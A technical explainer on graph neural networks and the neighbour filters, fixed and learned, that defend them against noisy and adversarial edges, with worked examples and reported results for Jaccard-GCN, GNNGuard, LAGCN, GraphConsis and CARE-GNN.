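# Learned Similarity Filters for Noisy and Adversarial Neighbours in Graph Neural Networks

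## How a graph neural network uses neighbours, and how bad neighbours mislead it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers, accounts that follow other accounts, or reviews written by the same user. It classifies each item partly by using information from the items linked to it, which are called its neighbours. This information is usually useful, but a few misleading links can add enough misleading information to change the classification.

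One remedy is a neighbour filter, which removes some of an item's neighbours, or lowers their weight, before the network combines their information. The filter usually chooses these neighbours using a similarity measure, a function that scores each linked pair. The function may be a fixed formula, such as cosine or Jaccard similarity, or a learned similarity measure, which has parameters fitted to data. A learned measure needs a training signal that marks its scores as good or bad. This signal may come from known labels, the network's errors on its task, the existing links, simulated attacks or the judgements of a language model.

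### Graphs, labels and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) defines an attributed graph as one in which every node $v$ also has a feature vector $x_v$, a list of numbers that describes the node. An adjacency matrix $A$ stores the edges, with $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$, and $A_{uv} = 0$ otherwise. A node's degree is the number of its neighbours.

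In node classification, some nodes are labelled with their class, and the model predicts the labels of the others. The citation network Cora is a standard test. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) used a version with 2,708 nodes, 5,069 edges, 1,432 features per node and seven classes, and trained their models on the labels of 10% of the nodes.

A GNN works in layers, and each layer gives every node a new vector. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, split a layer into three functions: one computes the message that passes along each edge, one aggregates the messages that arrive at a node, and one updates the node's own vector with the result. The whole procedure goes by the name of message passing. The aggregation is often a plain mean. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give this formula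 for one such layer:

$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\Big(W \cdot \mathrm{MEAN}\big(\{h_v^{k-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{k-1}$ is the vector of node $v$ before layer $k$, and $h_v^0 = x_v$, the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $W$ is a weight matrix shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After two layers, a node's vector also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A classifier turns the last vector into a label, and training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions for labelled nodes close to their labels. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual undefended baseline in experiments, follows almost the same rule.

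### Seven nodes

Suppose each node has a single number as its feature, $W$ is 1, and the prediction is the sign of the mean. A node and its two genuine neighbours each have the feature +1, so their mean is +1 and the prediction is correct. If the node then gains four false neighbours, each with the feature −1, the mean over all seven nodes becomes (3 − 4)/7 = −1/7, and the prediction flips.

A hard filter either keeps or removes each neighbour. If it removes three of the four false neighbours, the remaining four nodes have a mean of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, so the prediction is correct again even though one false neighbour remains. A soft filter lowers weights instead. If each of the four false neighbours has a weight of ¼, the weighted mean is (3 − 4 × ¼)/(3 + 4 × ¼), which is also +0.5. GNNGuard, Zhang and Zitnik's defence, combines both methods by dropping the edges it rates as probably fake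 and reweighting the rest.

The same arithmetic shows that nodes with few honest neighbours are the most exposed. With $n$ honest values, including the node's own, and $k$ false ones, the mean is $(n-k)/(n+k)$, which turns negative once $k$ exceeds $n$. Three false neighbours are therefore enough to turn the mean negative for a node with one honest neighbour, while a node with twenty needs twenty-two. Ngo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked undefended networks. Only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes were misclassified, while low-degree nodes remained vulnerable.

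Real features are not limited to +1 and −1, so a bad neighbour can distort the average even more. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) treats an added edge as an extra data point in the average, and a single extreme data point can move a mean arbitrarily far. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) applies the same measure to GNNs. For a mean, one bad input is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the neighbourhood grows. This is a worst case, since an attacker who can only add links is limited to existing nodes. Still, in one attacked neighbourhood that Geisler and colleagues plotted, outliers making up about 25% of the inputs moved the mean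 outside the region spanned by the clean points.

The mean can be replaced with a more robust aggregate, such as the median, but the best achievable breakdown point is 0.5, which means the aggregate can fail once half the values are false. The median would not have helped the node in the example, because four of the seven values are false and so the median is −1 too. A filter that compares each neighbour with the node itself has a better chance of working, because its reference point is the node's own +1 rather than the majority.

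Some architectures limit the damage without a filter by keeping the node's own vector separate from the mean of its neighbours. The six neighbours in the example average −1/3, but if the node's own value counts for half, the result is +1/3 and the prediction stays correct. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved for a simplified linear network that extra weight on the node's own vector reduces the harm from a damaging edge change when links join nodes of the same class more often than chance would. The extra weight helps only to the extent that the node's own features are reliable.

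### Where bad neighbours come from

Some bad links are accidental. Kabal, Harzallah and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise*, distinguish structural noise (missing or spurious edges) from node-level noise (wrong or missing attributes). Software that extracts facts from text produces a lot of both. Their examples include edges that make Barack Obama a sibling of the White House and Boston the capital of the USA. A filter can deal with spurious edges but cannot restore missing ones.

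Noise in one part of a graph's data can also cause noise in another. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a user called Bob who sets up a fake profile. Alice and Tom connect with him because of it, and the platform then assigns Alice and Tom to the wrong community. The false features have led to false edges, which have led to false labels. These edges can be hard for a similarity filter to detect, since people who connect with someone because of his profile are likely to have similar profiles themselves.

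Other bad links are adversarial edges, which an attacker adds to cause wrong predictions. Changing the links of other people's accounts is often impractical, so *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (2022) concentrates on attacks that inject new nodes. It points out that opening new accounts on a social network is feasible and hard to detect. Injecting nodes also lets the attacker control their features, which changing edges alone does not.

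*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes two forms of camouflage, in which fraudsters imitate honest users. In feature camouflage, fraudsters disguise their own features, for instance by putting special characters into a fake review or by having a language model write it. In relation camouflage, they link themselves to many honest users. The node to classify is now dishonest, so the signs in the example are reversed. A fraudster at −1 with two accomplices at −1 and four honest neighbours at +1 gets an average of +1/7 and passes as honest. In a Yelp dataset used in the paper, one relation links reviews of the same product with the same star rating, and only 5% of a fraudulent review's neighbours under that relation are also fraudulent. Camouflage does not account for all of this, since only 14.5% of the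 nodes in the dataset are fraudulent.

Accuracy is a poor measure on such imbalanced data. A model that labelled every Yelp review honest would be 85.5% accurate but detect no fraud. Fraud researchers therefore report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive (fraudulent) node above a random negative one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

### Evasion, poisoning and budgets

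An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph or the labels from which the model learns. Either may aim at one chosen node or at accuracy overall. The budget $\Delta$ is the number of changes that the attacker may make. For an attack on edges, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, state the poisoning problem in this form:

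$$\max_{A'} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X), y\big), \quad \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The attacker looks for the altered matrix $A'$ that does the most damage to a model $f$ whose weights $\theta^*$ come from training on $A'$. $X$ holds the features and $y$ the labels. The last condition counts changed entries, with a factor of 2 because each undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix. In an evasion attack, $\theta^*$ comes from training on the clean graph and stays fixed.

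Changing a single edge can be enough to make a GCN misclassify a node. Ngo and colleagues tested six optimised evasion attacks that changed one edge per target on three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The attacks made a plain GCN misclassify between 23% and 36% of the targets it had previously classified correctly. A simpler attack, which chose edges by degree and features without optimisation, caused errors on 11% to 15%. A fifth of the targets were the nodes with the least confident correct predictions and another fifth were those with the lowest degree, so these rates don't represent a typical node.

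Attacks are limited to a small budget so that the target's true label should stay the same, which would make a changed prediction an error. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) disputes this for nodes of low degree, because one or two added edges often changed the correct label in its synthetic graphs. In such cases, a defence that keeps the old prediction is wrong, even though changing it would be counted as a successful attack.

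### The argument for filtering

Whether a filter can help depends on how nodes' labels relate to their links. A same-class edge joins two nodes with the same true label, and a cross-class edge joins two with different ones. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the tendency to differ. The usual measure is the homophily ratio $h$, the fraction of edges that are same-class. Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, count a graph as highly homophilous if $h$ is about 0.5 or more. Zhu and colleagues compare $h$ with the value expected from random wiring, which is one divided by the number of classes if the classes are of equal size. The choice of comparison matters for a benchmark graph such as Chameleon, which has five classes and an $h$ of 0.23, low in absolute terms but roughly what chance would give.

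The case for filtering by similarity then rests on four premises:

1. The harmful neighbours are those with a different label.
2. The similarity score separates them from the rest.
3. An attacker cannot cheaply make harmful neighbours score well.
4. Wrongly removed good neighbours cost less than the bad ones would have.

If all four hold, removing or down-weighting the neighbours with low scores improves predictions. But each can be false independently of the others.

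A theorem supports Premise 1 on homophilous graphs. For a simplified two-layer linear network, Zhu and colleagues proved that a single edge change increases the attacker's success only if it adds an edge between classes or removes one within a class. Premise 1 fails in a small graph that Ma and colleagues constructed, where blue nodes have the value 0, orange nodes have the value 1 and every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Averaging the neighbours gives every blue node 1 and every orange node 0, so the classes remain perfectly separate. A filter that removed cross-class edges would remove every edge in this graph.

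The Yelp reviews are a counterexample to premise 2. Reviews by the same user mostly share a label (0.90 on the measure that Dou and colleagues use), while reviews with the same product and star rating mostly do not (0.05). Yet the average feature similarity of linked reviews is only slightly lower in the second case, at 0.77 compared with 0.83. An average over all features can hide a few that distinguish the classes, and a learned measure might find those.

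A score that works on ordinary data may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the obvious way to get round a filter is to use only edges it accepts. The injection method in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) works against premise 3 in this way, by choosing malicious nodes that do damage while preserving the graph's usual similarity between neighbours.

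As for premise 4, Kabal and colleagues had a language model check each extracted fact against its source sentence, then deleted the facts it judged unsupported. They found that this cleaning could lower performance even though the graph did contain errors. In a more extreme case, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard deleted every edge of the Chameleon graph. No attack on it then succeeded, because there was no message passing left to attack. In a separate, earlier experiment on that graph, Ma and colleagues found that a GCN using the edges reached 68% accuracy, while a network using only the features reached 48%.

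## Filtering with fixed similarity measures

The simplest neighbour filters score each edge with a fixed formula, usually Jaccard or cosine similarity. They need no labels or training, so a learned measure is worth training only if it performs better.

### Jaccard and cosine similarity

Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items found in either. It suits citation networks such as Cora, where each feature records whether a certain word occurs in a paper. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, write it as

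$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words that occur in both papers, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count those that occur in only one. Suppose one paper contains the words "graph", "network", "attack" and "defence", and another contains "graph", "network" and "protein". They share two of five words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.4. Words missing from both papers don't count. With Cora's 1,433 features, these two papers would otherwise agree on 1,430 of them and look almost identical.

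Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two feature vectors:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\| \, \|x_v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the two papers above, it is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. For yes-or-no features, both measures are zero exactly when two nodes share no features.

Unlike Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity handles numeric features, but it does not depend on their overall size. Suppose one account posts 2 reviews a day, 1 of them with five stars, and another posts 20 a day, 10 of them with five stars. The dot product of their vectors, (2, 1) and (20, 10), is 50, and so is the product of the vectors' lengths, √5 × √500. The cosine is therefore 1, although one account is ten times as active. Ignoring size is useful for comparing a short paper with a long one on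 the same subject, but in fraud detection the tenfold difference could be the best clue available.

### The Jaccard defence

Wu and colleagues started with a learned filter and replaced it with a fixed one. They chose a single node in Cora-ML, a version of Cora, that a GCN classified correctly with high confidence. They attacked it with Nettack, a poisoning method that selects its changes to the graph one at a time, and the retrained GCN misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. They then made the edge weights trainable, changing nothing else in the model, and the GCN classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity had received low weights. This suggested that Jaccard similarity alone might be enough to filter the edges, with no extra parameters.

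The shortcut depends on a regularity in the attacks that Wu and colleagues examined. These attacks mostly added edges, and the new edges tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one case, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours. It deleted the link to a neighbour with a Jaccard similarity of 0.113 and added links to two nodes that had no features in common with the target. (As that example shows, a score of 0.113 can count as similar in a citation network, where even genuine neighbours share few words.)

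The resulting defence removes every edge with a Jaccard similarity of zero in a single pass before training. Wu and colleagues tested it against four attacks on 40 target nodes in each of two citation networks. Without the filter, the retrained GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly. With it, the GCN classified between 60% and 78% correctly on Cora-ML and between 78% and 83% on CiteSeer. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on CiteSeer. These averages exclude runs with unusually low accuracy. None of the four attacks was adapted to the filter. The method is still a standard baseline, and Ngo and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark as Jaccard-GCN.

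In *EdgePruner*, Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern in a different kind of attack, CLGA. It poisons graphs used for contrastive learning, which trains a network's representations without labels. With a budget of 10% of the edges, CLGA added 528 edges to Cora and deleted none. The genuine edges had an average cosine similarity of 0.167, compared with 0.029 for the adversarial ones.

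However, the similarity level that separates the two groups varies between graphs. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products, Kato and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.495 for genuine edges and 0.297 for adversarial ones. That adversarial average is higher than the average for genuine edges in Cora, so no single threshold would work for both graphs. The benefit of using similarity also varied. EdgePruner removes edges based on their effect on the training loss, and can also require that they have low cosine similarity. In one version of the method, this requirement raised accuracy under attack from 85.4% to 90.9% on Coauthor-CS, a graph of researchers, but lowered it from 82.6% to 81.2% on Amazon-Computers.

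A filter based on features also needs nodes that have features. Wu and colleagues could not test theirs on Polblogs, a network of political blogs that has only links. One alternative is to apply the same formulas to the nodes' sets of neighbours, so that two nodes count as similar if they have many neighbours in common. *Crypto'Graph* (Azogagh, Birba and colleagues, 2023) does this to find suspicious links in a graph split between two owners. But an attacker who adds edges changes these sets without changing the features.

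### GNNGuard

The Jaccard defence filters the graph once, before training. GNNGuard (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) filters it in four steps in every layer of the network.

The first step computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of each pair of linked nodes. In the first layer it uses their original features, and in later layers it uses the vectors the network has produced so far.

The second step turns these scores into weights within each neighbourhood. If $n_u$ is the number of $u$'s neighbours with a non-zero score, the weights are

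$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n_u + 1}$$

where $\alpha_{uu}$ is the weight of the node itself. Suppose $u$ has three neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, and $u$ keeps 0.25 for itself. The dissimilar neighbour has lost most of its influence. But the weights are relative, and this causes a problem in small neighbourhoods. If that dissimilar neighbour, $v$, has no links except the one to $u$, then $u$'s weight in $v$'s neighbourhood is 0.5, and it would be 0.5 for any other positive similarity as well.

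The third step removes edges. An edge has one weight in each direction, here 0.05 and 0.5. The step multiplies these weights by two trained parameters $W$, adds the products, and passes the sum through a function $\sigma$ that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If the value is below a threshold, which Zhang and Zitnik set at 0.5, the edge's weight becomes zero. If the parameters are 1 and −0.2, the sum is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. If $\sigma$ is the usual sigmoid function, the result is about 0.49, so $u$ drops the neighbour.

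This rule has limited flexibility because a sigmoid is below 0.5 exactly when its input is negative. For positive similarities, two positive parameters would keep every edge and two negative ones would remove every edge. The parameters are also hard to train because gradient descent uses the slope to adjust them, and a yes-or-no threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

The fourth step, which Zhang and Zitnik call layer-wise graph memory, blends each weight with its value from the previous layer:

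$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta \, \omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1 - \beta) \, \hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$ is the weight after pruning in layer $k$, and $\beta$ is a trained number between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.3, an edge with a weight of 0.4 in the first layer still has a weight of 0.12 after the second layer prunes it. This prevents abrupt changes in the graph between layers, because such changes can make training unstable. The network then multiplies each message by $\omega_{uv}^{k}$ before aggregating.

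In the original tests, Zhang and Zitnik used Nettack to change as many edges at each target node as the node had neighbours. The table gives the percentage of target nodes that a GCN then classified correctly.

| Graph | No defence | Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| CiteSeer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv (computer science papers) | 23.5 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| Disease Pathway (proteins) | 21.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 |

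Zhang and Zitnik describe this as a recovery to roughly the level before the attack, since an unattacked GCN is 82.6% accurate on Cora and 72.1% accurate on CiteSeer. But they chose only targets that the network had already classified correctly, so a full recovery would be 100%. GNNGuard's lead over the Jaccard filter was much smaller when the attack was designed to lower overall accuracy. After such an attack changed 20% of Cora's edges, the GCN was 57.8% accurate without a defence, 68.4% with the Jaccard filter and 71.4% with GNNGuard. On the clean graph, GNNGuard lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one point. These results date from 2020 and come from attacks that were not designed to get past GNNGuard.

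Zhang and Zitnik also switched off parts of the method on ogbn-arxiv. The GCN's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 40.5% without the memory and to 35.0% without pruning, so pruning mattered more. But the benefit may not have come from trained pruning, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the released code disables that step and instead removes edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1. If the published results came from that code, they are evidence for a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1 lies between Kato and colleagues' two averages for Cora, but on Amazon-Computers it is far below the average for adversarial edges, and most of those edges would pass it in the first layer.

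### Three senses of "learned"

GNNGuard falls between fixed and learned filters. Its similarity formula has no parameters, but from the second layer on, it compares vectors that the network has learned. The published version also has trained parameters for pruning. Calling such a filter "learned" can therefore refer to the vectors it compares or to its pruning parameters.

In the weakest sense of a learned filter, training changes the node vectors but not the similarity formula. Two nodes may become more similar because their vectors change. The training signal may not even reach the scores. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that GNNGuard's code leaves scoring, normalisation and pruning out of back-propagation, the procedure that traces errors back to the parameters that caused them. The network learns vectors that are useful for classification, but training does not correct wrong similarity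 scores. In the released code, training directly adjusts only one part of the filter, the memory coefficient.

In a second sense, the metric itself is learned, which means that the formula has parameters. Dou and colleagues mention two earlier examples, a parameterised cosine similarity and a measure based on the Mahalanobis distance, which can be written as

$$d_M(x_u, x_v) = \sqrt{(x_u - x_v)^\top M \, (x_u - x_v)}$$

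where training sets the matrix $M$ and so decides how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. A parameterised cosine can do something similar by multiplying each feature by a trained weight first. Take the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and suppose only the second feature distinguishes the classes. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.92. If training reduces the first feature's weight to 0.1, the vectors become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6.

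However, training cannot remove every weakness of a similarity formula. The two accounts with the vectors (2, 1) and (20, 10) still have a cosine similarity of 1 under any positive feature weights, because one vector remains ten times the other. A Mahalanobis distance can separate them.

In a third sense, two nodes are similar if their predicted labels agree. A small classifier learns to predict each node's label from its own vector, and the filter compares the predictions. If the estimated probabilities of fraud are 0.9 and 0.2, the similarity might be 1 − |0.9 − 0.2| = 0.3. Two nodes with very different features can get a perfect score if the classifier gives them the same probability. CARE-GNN, a fraud detector by Dou and colleagues, uses a measure of this kind.

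### The Yelp and Amazon review graphs

In 2020, Dou and colleagues used statistics from two graphs of online reviews to argue for learned similarity measures. Nodes are reviews in the Yelp graph and users in the Amazon graph, where users count as fraudulent if few people found their reviews helpful. Each graph has three kinds of edges. For each kind, Dou and colleagues report an average feature similarity, based on Euclidean distance, and a label similarity, which they describe as the share of edges that join nodes with the same label.

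Dou and colleagues concluded that an untrained measure could not tell fraudulent neighbours from honest ones. Their main evidence came from the Yelp graph, where links by user and links by product differ widely in label similarity but barely in feature similarity. They reported a label similarity of just 0.05 for reviews of the same product in the same month.

The figure of 0.05 cannot be right as a share of all edges. Since 85.5% of the reviews are honest, linking them at random would make about 75% of edges same-class (0.855² + 0.145²). All reviews of one product in one month are linked to each other, and such a group has the most cross-class edges when half its reviews are fraudulent. The graph has 45,954 reviews and 573,616 edges of this kind, so at least 48% of these edges must be same-class, however the fraudulent reviews are distributed. *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly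 Detection* (2026) reports a same-class share of 77.3% for all three kinds of links together. It also reports that, on average, 86.7% of an honest review's neighbours share its label, compared with 19.5% of a fraudulent review's neighbours.

On the page that hosts their code, Dou, Liu and colleagues state that the similarity scores in their 2020 paper are incorrect, and they give new ones computed for fraudulent nodes only. The low original figures make more sense as a description of fraudsters' neighbours, and one passage of the paper describes them that way, but they are wrong even for that purpose.

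| Links between | Feature similarity, 2020 paper | Feature similarity, corrected | Label similarity, 2020 paper | Label similarity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: reviews by the same user | 0.83 | 0.991 | 0.90 | 0.909 |
| Yelp: same product and month | 0.79 | 0.988 | 0.05 | 0.176 |
| Yelp: same product and star rating | 0.77 | 0.988 | 0.05 | 0.186 |
| Amazon: users who reviewed the same product | 0.61 | 0.711 | 0.19 | 0.167 |
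| Amazon: same star rating within a week | 0.64 | 0.687 | 0.04 | 0.056 |
| Amazon: similar review texts | 0.71 | 0.697 | 0.03 | 0.053 |

*Reinforced Neighborhood Selection Guided Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which extends CARE-GNN, still repeats the old figures of 0.64 and 0.04 for Amazon users with the same star rating.

The correction weakens the evidence for relation camouflage on Yelp. The old figure of 5% was well below the 14.5% expected by chance, as if fraudsters were keeping away from each other. The corrected shares of 17.6% and 18.6% are slightly above what random linking would give. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) reaches a similar result with a homophily score that allows for the sizes of the classes. The score is 0.054 for Yelp and 0.051 for Amazon, close to the zero expected if links were unrelated to labels. (That these values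 resemble the withdrawn 0.05 is a coincidence.)

Fraudsters don't need to hide for their neighbours to be a problem, though. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Generation is better than Modification*, analysed a synthetic graph with two classes whose average features are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. If a fraction $h_0$ of the neighbours of class 0 nodes and a fraction $h_1$ of the neighbours of class 1 nodes share the node's label, averaging the neighbours changes the difference between the classes from $\mu_0 - \mu_1$ to

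$$(h_0 + h_1 - 1)(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

They proved that misclassification becomes more likely as $h_0 + h_1$ approaches 1. With Yelp's averages of 0.867 and 0.195, the factor is 0.062, so about 6% of the original difference would remain. If a filter raised the fraudulent reviews' share to 0.5 without changing the honest reviews' share, 37% would remain. The model is simpler than a real review graph, but it shows how much a filter could help on Yelp if its scores separated the classes.

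The corrected figures strengthen the case against fixed measures. The label similarity of Yelp's links ranges from 0.176 to 0.909, while their feature similarity differs by only 0.003. The Amazon graph provides more direct evidence, because one of its relations was built with a fixed similarity measure. It links pairs of users whose review texts rank in the top 5% for similarity by a standard formula based on word counts. Only 5.3% of a fraudulent user's neighbours under this relation are also fraudulent, which is lower than the 9.5% fraud rate that the 2020 paper gives for all users in the graph.

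Still, these averages do not show whether a fixed measure can filter neighbours. A filter has to rank the neighbours of a single node, and an average over a whole relation could hide a small but consistent difference between its fraudulent and honest members. A direct test would measure how often a fraudulent node is more similar to a fraudulent neighbour than to an honest one. The Yelp averages are also so close to 1 that the measure may give almost any two reviews a high score.

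The Yelp graph has 32 features for each review, including its length, its percentage of capital letters and how far its rating is from the product's average. A plain Euclidean distance does not account for which of these matter for fraud. Dou and colleagues proposed learning this from expert labels, because some fake reviews are too well disguised for ordinary readers to recognise.

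## A similarity measure trained on node labels

If harmful neighbours are those with a different label, the most direct way to train a filter is with labelled nodes. The filter learns from them to predict which edges connect nodes of different classes, and it can then remove such edges anywhere in the graph. CARE-GNN, the fraud detector that Dou and colleagues published in 2020, works this way, and several later detectors reuse its similarity measure. It builds on two earlier methods, LAGCN, which learned from labels but was not designed for fraud detection, and GraphConsis, a fraud detector that used a fixed formula.

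### Predicting whether two nodes share a label

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Label-Aware Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a small neural network to decide whether two nodes have the same label. The training examples for their method, LAGCN, are edges between labelled nodes. For a pair with vectors $e_u$ and $e_v$, the network receives three combinations of the two:

$$|e_u - e_v|, \qquad e_u + e_v, \qquad e_u \circ e_v$$

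where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. All three stay the same if $u$ and $v$ swap places, so the answer cannot depend on their order.

LAGCN deletes every edge that the network classifies as cross-class. It then runs the same network on each node's neighbours' neighbours and links the node to those the network predicts share its label, up to a set number of neighbours. LAGCN does this before the GNN starts training, so any GNN can use the cleaned graph.

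Chen and colleagues also worked out how accurate such a filter has to be. Suppose it keeps a fraction $k_s$ of a node's same-class neighbours and a fraction $k_c$ of its cross-class neighbours. If the node starts with $n_s$ and $n_c$ of them, the same-class share after filtering is

$$\frac{k_s n_s}{k_s n_s + k_c n_c}$$

A filter that keeps a fraction $k_s$ of same-class neighbours and $k_c$ of cross-class neighbours raises the same-class share whenever $k_s > k_c$. For example, if a node has four same-class and six cross-class neighbours, a filter with $k_s = 0.8$ and $k_c = 0.4$ keeps on average 3.2 same-class and 2.4 cross-class neighbours, which raises the same-class share from 40% to 57%.

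Chen and colleagues concluded that filtering helps as long as $k_s > k_c$. But their argument covers only the expected value of the average over the neighbours, and an average over fewer neighbours is noisier. A filter that kept 2% of same-class neighbours and 1% of cross-class ones would meet the condition but leave most papers in a citation network with no neighbours. The condition is therefore too weak to establish premise 4, that wrongly removing some neighbours does less harm than the bad ones would have done.

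LAGCN raised the share of edges joining nodes of the same class from 85% to 90% on Cora and from 80% to 96% on PubMed. GCN accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.3% on Cora and from 78.5% to 87.8% on PubMed. The large gain on PubMed may come partly from extra labels, because the edge classifier learned from the whole training set and the GCN from only a small part of it. GraphSAGE, the network of Hamilton and colleagues, already used all the training labels, and its accuracy on PubMed rose by only 2.4 points.

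The gains were larger on graphs with many bad edges. When Chen and colleagues gave every node in Cora five extra cross-class neighbours, the same-class share fell to 30% and the GCN's accuracy to 39.2%. LAGCN raised the share to 67% and the accuracy to 66.9%. However, this experiment tested noise, not an attack designed to get past the classifier.

A later paper in the same line, *Neighbor Enhanced Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Classification and Recommendation* (2022), replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1. It also mentions the simpler approach of predicting both nodes' labels and checking whether they agree. CARE-GNN had already done something close to this.

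A pair classifier can learn that two nodes belong together without identifying their class, for instance because two papers share a rare technical term. But it runs once for every edge, while a node classifier runs once for every node. The Yelp graph has about 3.8 million edges and only 45,954 nodes.

### GraphConsis

The immediate forerunner of CARE-GNN came from largely the same research group. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating the Inconsistency Problem of Applying Graph Neural Network to Fraud Detection*, proposed GraphConsis, which scores each linked pair with a fixed formula:

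$$s(u,v) = \exp\left(-\|h_u - h_v\|^2\right)$$

Here $h_u$ and $h_v$ are the nodes' current vectors. The score is 1 for identical vectors, 0.37 for vectors at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. GraphConsis discards neighbours that score below a threshold, then samples from the rest in proportion to their scores. With a threshold of 0.2 and three neighbours that score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it discards the third and samples the other two with probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓.

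This filter is learned only in the sense that training changes the vectors it compares. Part of each vector is a trained "context embedding" meant to represent the node's position in the graph. GraphConsis also learns how much weight to give each kind of link.

The Yelp results show how much damage unfiltered neighbours can do. With 40% of the labels for training, a logistic regression that used only the text of each review had an AUC of 61.4%, higher than GraphConsis (59.1%) and the best of the three unfiltered GNNs (55.1%). GraphConsis did better than the regression only with more labels. When 80% were available, it reached 74.3%, against 67.5% for the regression. Liu, Dou and colleagues left the automatic choice of a suitable threshold for each kind of link to future work.

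### How CARE-GNN scores a pair of nodes

CARE-GNN replaces the fixed formula with a classifier that learns from labels. Dou and colleagues give it a single layer, so it computes one weighted sum of a node's features and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1:

$$s_v = \tanh(w \cdot x_v + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that fraudulent nodes get high scores and honest ones get low scores. The distance between two nodes is the absolute difference of their scores, and their similarity is one minus that distance:

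$$D(v,u) = |s_v - s_u|, \qquad S(v,u) = 1 - D(v,u)$$

Suppose a node has a score of 0.8 and four neighbours with scores of 0.75, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5.

| Neighbour's score | Distance | Similarity | Kept, if the filter keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | no |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 | no |

The last similarity is negative because two scores can differ by as much as 2. This doesn't affect the filter, which uses similarities only to rank the neighbours. *Advanced Financial Fraud Detection Using GNN-CL Model* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distance but defines similarity as $1/(1+D)$. This changes the four values to 0.95, 0.91, 0.59 and 0.43, but the filter would keep the same two neighbours.

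Without the tanh, the measure would be a very simple Mahalanobis distance, $|w \cdot (x_v - x_u)|$, which compares the nodes along only one direction in feature space. This helps if only a few of Yelp's features distinguish fake reviews from real ones, because training can give those features most of the weight.

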